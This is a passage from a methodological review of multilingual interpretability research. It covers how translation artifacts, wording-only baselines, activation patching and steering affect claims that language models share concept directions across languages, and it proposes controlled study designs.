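Maraia and colleagues used syllogisms such as "All flowers are plants. No blossoms are plants. Therefore, some blossoms are not flowers." They trained a validity probe on English syllogisms only. In the four main models, it was 92 to 97% accurate in English and 81 to 92% accurate on average in the other languages. The steering results depend heavily on this probe because, at the strength they used, their simplest method replaces the activation with the average for whichever class the probe selects.

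That method raised Qwen-2.5-7B's average accuracy outside English from 65% to 83%. In Mistral-7B, however, it lowered accuracy from 61% to 57% in Bengali and from 59% to 50% in Telugu. Mistral may represent validity differently in those languages, or the translations may be worse. We can't tell which from translated test items alone. Wording affects accuracy within English too. When Maraia and colleagues rephrased the English syllogisms, Qwen's accuracy without steering fell from 78% to 68%, almost as low as its average in the other languages.

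The figurative-language study may have a bigger problem because its two classes come from different sources. In English, for example, the ironic texts are tweets and the literal ones are image captions. The names of the Spanish and German caption sets suggest they are translations of MS COCO, an English collection. If so, and if the figurative texts are native, all the literal texts and none of the figurative ones are translated in those two languages. The Spanish and German directions would each contain the whole translation trace with a negative sign, which could raise the cosine between them considerably.

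The choice of literal texts affects the results of steering. When the researchers replaced the captions with literal examples from the figurative datasets, the effect of steering Qwen3-8B within a single language changed from +5.8 to −1.8 percentage points for metaphor and from +2.3 to +13.5 for irony. In another test, with English and Chinese as the output languages, steering with directions for the wrong figurative categories raised the share of texts with the intended device by 6.7 points, compared with 9.2 for the right category. Much of the effect may therefore come from a general contrast between plain captions and livelier writing.

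### Why translation can weaken one class more than the other

If a dataset contrasts insults with plain requests, translation will change the insults much more. Translated requests usually still sound natural. "Could you send me the report?" becomes "Könnten Sie mir den Bericht schicken?", which a German might well have written. But an angry German might write "Du hast doch nicht alle Tassen im Schrank" (literally "you don't have all the cups in the cupboard"), while a translator given "You're out of your mind" would probably choose the plainer "Du bist verrückt". Irony also loses some of its force. "Oh great, the train's late again" could become "Oh großartig, der Zug hat wieder Verspätung", although a German would more likely say "Na toll".

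This can make languages look more alike than they are, even without any trace of translation. Suppose that the hostility direction in each language has a general part of length 1, common to all languages, and a part of length $a$ for that language's own way of insulting people. If the language-specific parts are perpendicular to each other and to the general part, then

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_A,\mathbf{d}_B) = \frac{1}{1+a^2}.$$

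With native texts and $a = 1$, the cosine is 0.5. It rises to 0.8 if translation removes half of the language-specific part, and to 1 if translation removes all of it. The general part is real in each case, but the translated data would make the language-specific part look smaller than it is in native texts.

Translation can also lose the concept altogether. If half of the ironic texts no longer read as ironic, the concept part of the direction is half as long, while any leftover trace of translation keeps its length. In the earlier example, $k$ would double from 0.3 to 0.6, and the cosine between unrelated concepts would rise from 0.08 to 0.26.

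Truth datasets can have the same problem. For *Truth Knows No Language* (2025), Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues had professionals translate TruthfulQA, a set of 817 English questions that invite popular misconceptions, into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. Most of the proverbs had no established equivalent, so the translators rendered them literally, including in a question about the benefits of eating an apple a day. A false answer about keeping the doctor away repeats a familiar saying in English, but in Basque it may just be an odd claim about apples. The true answers don't depend on a saying, so a truth direction computed from the English questions could partly reflect a difference in how familiar the phrases are, which is weaker in the Basque version.

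No study appears to have measured how much each class loses in translation, so the size of these effects is unknown. The effects should be small for grammatical number or negation and largest for concepts that people express through idiom, tone or shared culture.

### What back-translation checks miss

Researchers often check a translation by translating it back into English and comparing the result with the original. Maraia and colleagues did this for their syllogisms, where it works well. In French, for example, "flower" and "blossom" can both become "fleur", which would turn the conclusion above into "certaines fleurs ne sont pas des fleurs". The back-translation, "some flowers are not flowers", makes the error obvious.

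With idioms, a back-translation check can favour the worse translation. "Está lloviendo gatos y perros", a word-for-word Spanish version of "It's raining cats and dogs", is not a Spanish idiom, but it translates back to exactly the original sentence. The natural translation, "Está lloviendo a cántaros", may translate back to "It's pouring". A researcher who discards poor matches would keep the bad translation and lose the good one. If most of the idioms are in one class, this filter makes that class more literal and leaves the other almost unchanged.

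Changes of tone are also easy to miss in a back-translation. If "You're out of your mind" is translated into German as "Du bist verrückt", it comes back as "You're crazy", which is close enough in meaning to pass. Some errors don't appear in the English at all. If a system translates an insult with the polite "vous", a French reader will notice, but the back-translation will contain an ordinary "you".

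Bilingual reviewers can catch such problems if researchers tell them what to check. In the syllogism study, reviewers checked that word choice had not changed how plausible a conclusion was, and the researchers revised or removed doubtful items. For irony or insults, reviewers would need to judge whether a native speaker would phrase the text that way and whether it is as ironic or rude as the original.

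### Two comparisons of model behaviour

No study seems to have computed a direction for one concept from both native and translated texts in the same language. Cegin and colleagues come closest among studies of activations, but their vectors separate human from back-translated text and don't represent a concept expressed in the text. Two other studies directly compare different kinds of dataset, but they measure models' answers, not directions in their activations.

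Calvo Figueras and colleagues compared their professional translation with one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Six instruction-tuned models from the Llama and Gemma families answered both versions, and another model judged whether the answers were truthful:

| Language | Professional translation | Machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.2% | 71.3% |
| Catalan | 69.1% | 69.3% |
| Galician | 67.1% | 67.3% |
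| Basque | 55.1% | 56.1% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, even though the machine and professional translations differed considerably in wording. On BLEU, which scores overlap in word sequences from 0 to 100, the machine translation scored 60.0 against the professional one in Galician and 29.9 in Basque.

The averages hide many changes in individual answers. In a typical comparison, the judge labelled about 100 of the 817 answers (12%) differently. If two versions differ by one percentage point, or about eight questions, then roughly 54 of those labels changed in one direction and 46 in the other. The researchers found no pattern in these changes, and often a synonym was enough to turn a truthful answer into an untruthful one. Some could also be errors by the judge, whose agreement with human raters was good but not perfect (a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 to 0.75, with a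 maximum of 1). Without a second professional translation for comparison, we can't tell how many of the changes are specific to machine translation.

This is mildly reassuring for concept directions. A difference-in-means averages over many texts, so changes without a pattern should mostly cancel. But the activations could change systematically while the answers stay the same. Both versions were also translated from the same English source, so the study compares two kinds of translation and has no native-authored condition. More than half of the questions (529 of 817) depend on a particular time or place, often the United States.

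*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared 29 models' scores on a translated test with their scores on tests originally written in the same languages. The translated test was MMLU, a large English collection of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, machine-translated with DeepL into Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian.

They measured agreement between two rankings of the models with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Better models tend to do better on any test, so the researchers also asked how much the translated test adds to a prediction based on model size and reading comprehension in that language. The last column gives the extra share of the variation in native scores that it explains:

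| Native test | Language | Kendall's tau | Extra variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| University entrance and professional exams | Swedish | 0.89 | 12.8% |
| School exams | Estonian | 0.88 | 2.4% |
| Exam questions from INCLUDE | Lithuanian | 0.87 | 7.6% |
| Public broadcaster's quiz | Norwegian | 0.85 | 4.1% |
| Citizenship and residence tests | Danish | 0.82 | 0.9% |
| Exam questions from INCLUDE | Estonian | 0.72 | 5.9% |
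| Facts about Sweden | Swedish | 0.51 | 3.5% |

A tau of 0.89 means that the two tests rank about 94% of model pairs in the same order, ignoring ties, and a tau of 0.51 means that they do so for about 76%. The extra variation that the translated test explains is harder to compare between rows. For the Estonian school exams, model size and reading comprehension already explained 95% of the variation, which left little for the translated test to add. By the researchers' criteria, the translated test added robust information in four of the seven cases and marginal information in two. For the facts about Sweden, the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.242).

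The two Swedish tests are the most informative pair. Both are compared with the same translated questions, yet agreement is 0.89 for one and 0.51 for the other. Translation quality can't explain that difference, so the cause must lie in the native tests. The test with lower agreement asks about Swedish people and events, which have little in common with MMLU, but it was also the only test without multiple-choice answers. Thellmann and colleagues can't separate the effects of content and format. Cultural content alone doesn't seem to prevent agreement, since the Norwegian quiz also covers a lot of local culture.

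A comparison of concept directions from native and translated text could have the same problem. If the two Swedish directions differed, the cause might be translation, or it might be that Swedes write about different topics from those in the translated texts.

### What native data gains and loses

Native-authored texts avoid traces of translation, but their content rarely matches across languages. In the datasets used by Reichman and colleagues, for example, the German texts are plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, the Hindi texts are short stories, the Spanish texts are tweets, and the French texts are journalism and encyclopedia articles for children.

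A difference-in-means cancels whatever is typical of old plays in general, so genre itself is less of a problem. Differences between the classes are the greater risk, for example if angry scenes are about honour and joyful ones about weddings. Anger may go with different topics in Hindi stories. Such accidental links usually differ between languages, so they tend to lower the cosine between the directions.

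Translated data tends to raise the cosine instead, because every version repeats the accidental links in the original. A high cosine is therefore stronger evidence for a shared concept if it comes from native texts. If the cosine is low, good translations give stronger evidence against a shared concept, since differences in topic can't explain the result. But native texts can also share confounds, as angry tweets in English and Spanish do if they mention the same politicians, and a poor translation can lower the cosine by itself.

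Reichman and colleagues found high agreement even though the texts did not match. Their reference was a synthetic dataset of neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions. They averaged the activations for each emotion in each human-written dataset and compared this average with the synthetic one for the same emotion. The mean cosine was 0.84 for both English and non-English datasets in the base version of Llama 3.1, and 0.93 for English and 0.94 for non-English datasets in the instruction-tuned version. Translation is unlikely to explain the agreement, since people wrote the texts separately in each language. But these are averages for single emotions, not differences between classes, so anisotropy could account for much of the similarity unless researchers first subtract each dataset's overall mean.

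Native data is also scarce. The figurative-language study has no suitable sarcasm dataset for Spanish or German, and only 200 German examples each for metaphor and irony, compared with up to 500 for the other combinations. Directions estimated from fewer examples are noisier, which lowers the cosine further. For many smaller languages, translated data may be the only data available.

### Designs that combine both kinds of data

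Several designs could narrow this trade-off. None of them appears to have been tried on a concept direction, and the numbers below are invented.

**Native and translated texts in one language.** A researcher could compute one Swedish sentiment direction from native reviews and another from translated English reviews, then compare both with the English direction. Suppose the cosine with English is 0.80 for the translated reviews and 0.60 for the native ones. Part of this gap arises because the translated reviews have the same content as the English ones. The researcher can remove that part by splitting the English reviews, as described earlier, so that none contributes to both directions. If the cosine for the translated reviews then falls to 0.72, shared content accounts for 0.08 of the gap. The remaining 0.12 comes from translation or from differences between Swedish and English reviews.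 The researcher needs to use datasets of the same size for all three cosines, or noise will affect them differently.

**English translated into another language and back.** Here the language and the content stay the same, so any systematic change in the direction comes from translation. Let $\mathbf{t}^{+}$ be the mean activation of the back-translated positive texts minus that of the original positive texts, and let $\mathbf{t}^{-}$ be the same for the negative texts. Then

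$$\mathbf{d}_{\text{back-translated}} - \mathbf{d}_{\text{original}} = \mathbf{t}^{+} - \mathbf{t}^{-}.$$

If translation affects both classes equally, the right-hand side is zero and the direction doesn't change. If it tones down the insults but not the requests, the right-hand side is not zero. This is the easiest way to measure class-dependent loss because it needs no new texts. Cegin and colleagues already computed the average effect of back-translation in 11 languages, so they would only need to repeat this separately for positive and negative reviews.

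The main limitation is that a text goes through at least two translations, which may exaggerate the effect or undo part of it. Cegin and colleagues used two rounds with a small system and did not test other systems or numbers of rounds. The traces in back-translated English may also differ from those in Swedish translated from English. For example, an English idiom translated literally into Swedish would leave no trace if it turned back into the correct English idiom.

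**Translation in both directions.** Starting with native reviews in English and Swedish, a researcher translates each set into the other language:

| | Reviews written in English | Reviews written in Swedish |
|---|---|---|
| English version | Original | Translated |
| Swedish version | Translated | Original |

This gives four directions. One cosine compares the directions from the two original sets, and another compares those from the two translated sets. Both compare English with Swedish and cover the same content, but the first uses only native text and the second only translated text. If the cosine is 0.60 for the originals and 0.75 for the translations, translation has made the languages look more alike, either by adding a common trace or by removing what is specific to each language. Comparing the two columns shows whether agreement depends on the language the reviews came from. For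 smaller languages, translation into and out of the language may differ in quality, so reviewers should check both.

**Native rewriting of matched scenarios.** Researchers could give writers in each language the same short description, such as "a customer waits an hour for cold soup and complains to a friend". The writers would produce a complaint and a matching positive version in their own words, without seeing an English text. This keeps the topic the same and lets each writer choose natural idioms and insults. It costs more than translation, and the researchers would still have to check that length and formality don't differ between the classes.

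A pilot in the figurative-language study comes close to this, but a language model wrote the sentences. Each pair, in English or in Chinese, had a metaphorical and a literal sentence with nearly the same meaning, such as "His words were daggers to her heart" and "His words deeply hurt her emotionally". The study used 50 pairs per language to compute metaphor directions for Qwen3-8B. The Chinese direction raised the share of English texts with a metaphor from 30% to 83%, about the same as the 84% reached with the original Chinese texts and captions. In this case, at least, the transfer doesn't depend on contrasting metaphors with captions.

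However, the model that wrote the pairs also judged the results, and its Chinese may not be typical of native writing. Valentini and colleagues found, for German speeches, that a classifier can label much of what a model writes as translated. Human writers would avoid that problem and could manage 50 pairs per language.

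## Which tests separate a shared concept from a shared surface?

Before collecting new texts, researchers can check how much of a result the wording of their existing texts explains. They train a classifier on the words alone, without the language model, and use its accuracy as a baseline. A probe's accuracy is evidence about the model only if it exceeds this baseline.

### The wording-only floor

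*How High Is 0.6?* places a probe's score $R$ between a floor $F$ and a ceiling $C$, the best score that the full text allows:

$$U = \frac{R-F}{C-F}.$$

$U$ is 0 for a probe at the floor and 1 for a probe at the ceiling. For published probes of truth, the floor comes from a classifier that counts words, pairs of neighbouring words and short character sequences in the probe's own training texts. The true ceiling is unknown, so the paper sets it to 1, which can only make a positive $U$ smaller. A weak classifier sets the floor too low, which makes $U$ too large.

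Marks and Tegmark trained truth probes on comparisons such as "Sixty is larger than forty" and tested them on statements about what Spanish words mean. Within the number comparisons, the floor is 0.97 to 0.99, since the number words are enough to predict the answer. The classifier scores 0.49 on the Spanish vocabulary statements, no better than guessing, because the patterns it learned from number words don't apply there. The published probes reach 0.97, which gives a $U$ of $0.48/0.51$, or 0.94, so shared wording can't explain their performance. Both sets of statements are in English, however, so the probes transferred between topics and not between languages.

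Other well-known results look weaker next to their floors:

| What the probe predicts | Floor | Published probes | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, from number comparisons to Spanish words | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Location of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 to 0.91 | 0.70 to 0.77 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.36 | −0.17 to 0.04 |
| A user's gender, from a conversation | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
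| A user's education, from a conversation | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.24 |

The scores for locations are shares of variation explained, and the others are accuracies. Many New York place names contain a borough or a number, so their rough location can be inferred from spelling alone. The conversations came from language models playing users with a given gender or education, which can almost always be inferred from the words alone. $U$ is unstable when there is so little room above the floor, so these conversations can't show whether the model represents its user.

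For sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports 0.83 for a word classifier and 0.97 for a method based on activations, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Phrases such as "not bad" probably account for part of the gap. The gap is smaller for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a word classifier came within 0.01 to 0.08 of the probes.

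Several floors are worth trying. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which studies probes for unsafe prompts, compares single words, single words plus pairs of neighbouring words, sequences of three to five characters, and text length alone. It uses the character sequences as its floor because they did best.

### A floor for transfer between languages

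No study of concept directions appears to have published a floor for transfer between languages, but it would be easy to compute. For a sentiment probe that researchers train on English and test on Spanish, they would:

1. Split all the texts with the model's own tokenizer and count the tokens in each text.
2. Train a classifier on the English counts.
3. Apply it unchanged to the Spanish counts. Only tokens that occur in both languages can help it.
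4. Repeat this with character sequences, which also catch cognates that the tokenizer splits differently, such as "fantastic" and "fantástico".
5. Use the higher of the two scores as the floor.

As an invented example, suppose the probe scores 0.90 on Spanish, where the floor is 0.68, and 0.85 on Mandarin, where the floor is 0.52. With a ceiling of 1, $U$ is 0.69 for both languages, so the probe's apparent advantage in Spanish could come entirely from shared words. One can also compute a wording-only cosine from the same token counts, using the formula given earlier for directions made of token vectors.

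If the Spanish texts are translations of the English training texts, a name can reveal a text's label. The classifier and the probe should use the same training and test texts so that both have this advantage.

A floor can also fall below chance. A classifier trained on "larger than" statements gets every "smaller than" statement wrong, because each cue points to the opposite answer. The published probes scored 0.07 and 0.55 on this test. False friends could cause a milder reversal between languages. When the floor is below chance, $U$ is meaningless, and researchers should compare the raw scores.

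Some researchers use the model's starting vectors as a baseline instead of word counts. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe correctly identified which of ten emotions a text described 63.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for word counts and 54.5% for the starting vectors. The two baselines agree within one language but may differ between languages. If a model has learned similar starting vectors for "sad" and "triste", a classifier that uses them can transfer from English to Spanish without any shared spelling. Such transfer would be real sharing, so word or token counts are the better baseline for detecting a surface confound.

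In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write stories in English, Mandarin, Russian, Spanish and German for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as compassion and cruelty, and computed a difference-in-means direction for each pair. When they left one language out, the direction from the other four classified its stories almost perfectly, with a median score of 0.997 to 0.999. But within English, a word classifier already reaches 0.986. The relevant baseline for the transfer result would be the same classifier trained on the other four languages and tested on the one left out. It would probably score much lower, especially for Mandarin, which would make the transfer more impressive.

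### Patching a concept into another translation

A probe can exceed its floor by using information the model doesn't use, so researchers also intervene on the activations. Steering across languages is one such intervention, but it doesn't rule out a surface explanation. If an English sentiment direction contains part of the vector for "super", adding it may just make the model write "super" in German, and a judge would rate the result as positive.

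Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, designed a test that makes such copying much less likely. They gave Llama-2-7B five example translations followed by a new word to translate, such as the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They also ran prompts that translate "book" between other languages, and averaged the activations at the last token of the word for "book" over several language pairs. They then inserted this average at the last token of the French word for "lemon", from a chosen layer onwards. When the insertion started at layer 15 or earlier, the model tended to write the Chinese word for "book".

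The model had to combine a concept from some languages with an output language from another prompt. The answers being compared, such as "book" in Chinese and in Italian, were chosen to share no starting token. Averaging over languages improved the translations, which would be surprising if each language represented "book" in an incompatible way.

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, repeated the test on 26 training checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B. They used 256 pairs of nouns and counted only complete words as correct, because "organ" and "organizer" can begin with the same token. For most language pairs, inserting the averaged concept worked at least as well as asking for the translation directly, even early in training.

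In a manual analysis, they found surface effects in the ordinary translations. When translating from French to English, the model copied "coin" ("corner"), "course" ("racing") and "tour" ("tower") instead of translating them. With patching, it wrote "tower". But the patched prompt doesn't contain "tour". It asks for the translation of a different French word, and the inserted activations come from languages other than French and English. Because patching avoids the false friend, the improvement doesn't mean the model got better at translating it.

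Native speakers found that the remaining errors were more often partly right than completely wrong. Typical examples are "dress" for "skirt" and "drink" for "liquor", which are close in meaning but not in spelling. Some surface overlap is still possible when the output is Mandarin, because one of the source languages is Cantonese, which shares many characters with Mandarin. Leaving Cantonese out would give a cleaner test.

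In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) used a separate model for each language, each with its own vocabulary and training texts. They used parallel sentences to compute a rotation that maps the English model's activations onto the German model's. When they inserted a rotated English activation into the German model while it completed a sentence about a capital city, the German model switched to the English model's answer in most cases.

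Shared token vectors can't explain this result, because the models have none. But names in the parallel sentences might have helped to fit the rotation, and capital cities are also names. The result also supports a shared structure more than a shared direction, as with the two copies of English that Gaber and colleagues compared.

Patching provides strong evidence that models can represent a noun's meaning independently of its spelling. But it replaces a whole activation, so it doesn't test whether the difference between activations for positive and negative texts has the same direction in two languages.

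### Vectors that steer and vectors that stay the same

A vector can have a strong effect on the output without being the same in every language or format. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied seven relations between words, such as antonyms and plurals, in four Llama and Qwen models. The prompts gave a few examples and a new word, either as open questions in English, French or Spanish, or as multiple-choice questions in English.

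They selected attention heads in two ways. For *function vectors*, they scrambled the examples so that the examples no longer showed the task, restored one head's usual output, and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answer. For *concept vectors*, they looked for heads whose outputs were similar for prompts involving the same relation, regardless of language or format. Each vector is the sum of the selected heads' outputs. The top five heads for the two vectors did not overlap in any of the models.

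The researchers then steered with vectors for "antonym" on prompts that mixed English antonyms with translations into French. After "salty", the unsteered Llama-3.1-70B favoured the start of the French "salé" (49%) over "sweet" (2%). The table shows which token gained most from each vector, in percentage points:

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
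| Open questions in French | "su", the start of "sucré", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice in English | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector had the largest effect when the formats matched, but it also carried over the language or format of its source. In the larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts favoured French translations almost as much as those from French prompts did. They seem to contain a general signal for writing in a foreign language, so two such vectors could be similar because of that signal alone.

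In a further test, the prompts mixed Spanish antonyms with translations from Spanish into English. Concept vectors from English prompts raised the probability of the Spanish antonym, such as "muerto" ("dead") after "vivo" ("alive"), but not that of the English one. The effects were smaller than in the original test, but they are good evidence that the concept vector represents the relation and that the prompt determines the output language. Concept vectors had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples, so they can strengthen a task that is already present but can't introduce one.

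Neither kind of vector subtracts a negative class, so language and format have no chance to cancel as they would in a difference-in-means. The result still matters for concept directions, because a direction can contain one part that is the same in both languages and another that changes the output. Researchers can separate these by splitting two directions of length 1 into a common part and a difference:

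$$\mathbf{p} = \frac{\mathbf{d}_A+\mathbf{d}_B}{2}, \qquad \mathbf{q} = \frac{\mathbf{d}_A-\mathbf{d}_B}{2}.$$

The two parts are always perpendicular. With a cosine of 0.8, $\mathbf{p}$ has a length of 0.95 and $\mathbf{q}$ a length of 0.32. Researchers would scale both to the same length and steer with each. If only $\mathbf{q}$ changes the sentiment of the output, the high cosine comes from something that the model doesn't use to express sentiment. If $\mathbf{p}$ changes it, what the directions share has a causal effect on sentiment, although $\mathbf{p}$ could still reflect shared words.

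### Side effects of steering in several languages

A single success rate can hide what else steering does to a text. Scherbakov and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with 20 of their directions on prompts in seven languages. A judge rated concept expression and language mixing separately from 0 to 2, and the researchers counted how much of the output was in a script foreign to the prompt:

| Prompt language | Strength | Concept expression | Language mixing | Foreign script |
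|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, German, Spanish | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0% |
| | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0% |
| | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 6% |
| Mandarin | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 4% |
| | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 42% |
| | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 39% |
| Russian, Korean, Arabic | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 3% |
| | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 61% |
| | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 75% |

At the two higher strengths, only the first-person direction was credited with expressing its concept, and it made the model repeat "I". None of the other 19 concepts appeared in the text, even though the output had changed drastically.

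The table shows that overly strong steering damages Mandarin, Russian, Korean and Arabic text differently from English text. Someone comparing only success rates could mistake that damage for the absence of a shared concept. The table doesn't show that steering fails across languages, because the intervention was far too strong. The researchers scaled it by the average length of the activations, including the first token's, which made it 10 to 16 times as strong as in their main experiments at the same setting. Even the weakest setting in this experiment was therefore at least twice as strong as the strongest in the main ones.

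*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) gives a similar warning about steering a model into another language. The share of text in the target language is not enough to judge the steering, because the text may be repetitive or have lost its meaning. Random directions of the same length are a useful control, and in that study they rarely switched the language.

### A study design for a sentiment direction

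Suppose researchers want to know whether a model uses the same sentiment direction for English and Serbian film reviews. They compute one English direction, keep it fixed, and vary the Serbian reviews in three ways: originally written in Serbian or translated from English, in Latin or Cyrillic script, and with or without the names and words that also occur in English. Because Serbian is written in both scripts, they can change the script without changing anything else.

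This gives eight cosines with the English direction. Each needs a correction for noise and a baseline from unrelated concepts. The reviews to translate should be English reviews that were not used to compute the English direction.

| Serbian reviews | Script | Names and shared words | Favours a shared concept | Favours a surface confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | Latin | Kept | Nothing by itself, since both explanations predict a high cosine | A high cosine here but in no other row |
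| Translated | Latin | Replaced | Little change after replacement | A larger drop than replacement causes in Cyrillic |
| Translated | Cyrillic | Kept | About the same cosine as in Latin | A clearly lower cosine than in Latin |
| Translated | Cyrillic | Replaced | Little change after replacement | A drop, if names and loanwords still match by sound |
| Native | Latin | Kept | About the same cosine as for translated reviews | A clearly lower cosine than for translated reviews on similar topics |
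| Native | Latin | Replaced | Little change after replacement | A larger drop than replacement causes in Cyrillic |
| Native | Cyrillic | Kept | About the same cosine as in Latin | A clearly lower cosine than in Latin |
| Native | Cyrillic | Replaced | A cosine well above the baseline for unrelated concepts | A cosine near the baseline, despite high values elsewhere |

The last row is the strictest test, but a low cosine there could also mean that the model reads Cyrillic poorly or that replacement has changed the concept. Comparing the scripts helps with the second problem. Suppose that replacing words lowers the cosine from 0.75 to 0.55 in Latin and from 0.62 to 0.57 in Cyrillic. The change in content is the same in both scripts, but only the Latin version loses tokens that it shares with English. The effect of shared tokens is therefore roughly

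$$(0.75-0.55)-(0.62-0.57) = 0.15.$$

The other 0.05 probably comes from the change in content, though names and loanwords that match by sound could contribute too.

Replacing shared words can change the content, because those words are often part of how people express a concept. "Film je super" and "Film je odličan" both praise a film, but "super" is more casual. Replacing such words throughout would shift the sample from enthusiasm towards measured approval. Deleting every review that contains a shared word would be worse, since it might remove many of the most enthusiastic reviews. As a control, researchers can take the same number of words that do not occur in English, choose them to be about as common and as emotional as the shared words, and replace them with synonyms. If the cosine falls just as much, shared tokens do not explain the drop.

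Scherbakov and colleagues tested how much a direction depends on its most distinctive words, using English stories for ten concepts. They replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side with neutral nouns such as "thing" and "place". For eight of the concepts, the new direction had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the old one, but for "utilitarian push" it fell to 0.78. Replacing 60 other words left the cosines at 0.98 or higher. Most of these directions therefore don't depend on a few words, but the effect varies enough between concepts that each study should measure it. Many weaker cues remain after 60 replacements.

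Some of these controls take more work than others. A program can swap names, as long as the new names are equally common in positive and negative reviews. Replacing sentiment words requires native speakers, who must keep the strength and tone of each review. Converting the script takes almost no work, but it is possible in few languages, and the researchers need to check that a sentiment probe works equally well in both versions. Native and translated reviews involve the trade-off described earlier.

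Eight cells also require a lot of text. When Scherbakov and colleagues computed the same direction from two separate samples, the cosine between the two results was 0.39 to 0.47 with eight stories per side and 0.91 to 0.93 with 128. Reviews are often shorter than stories, so they would probably need larger samples. With too few reviews, noise could easily hide an effect of 0.15.

Finally, the researchers could steer the model with the English sentiment direction while it writes Serbian reviews in Latin and Cyrillic script. They would rate the reviews' sentiment and fluency, check their language and script, and count how often the model writes "super" and other words shared with English. If the reviews become more positive even without these words, and random directions don't have this effect, copied vocabulary can't explain the result.
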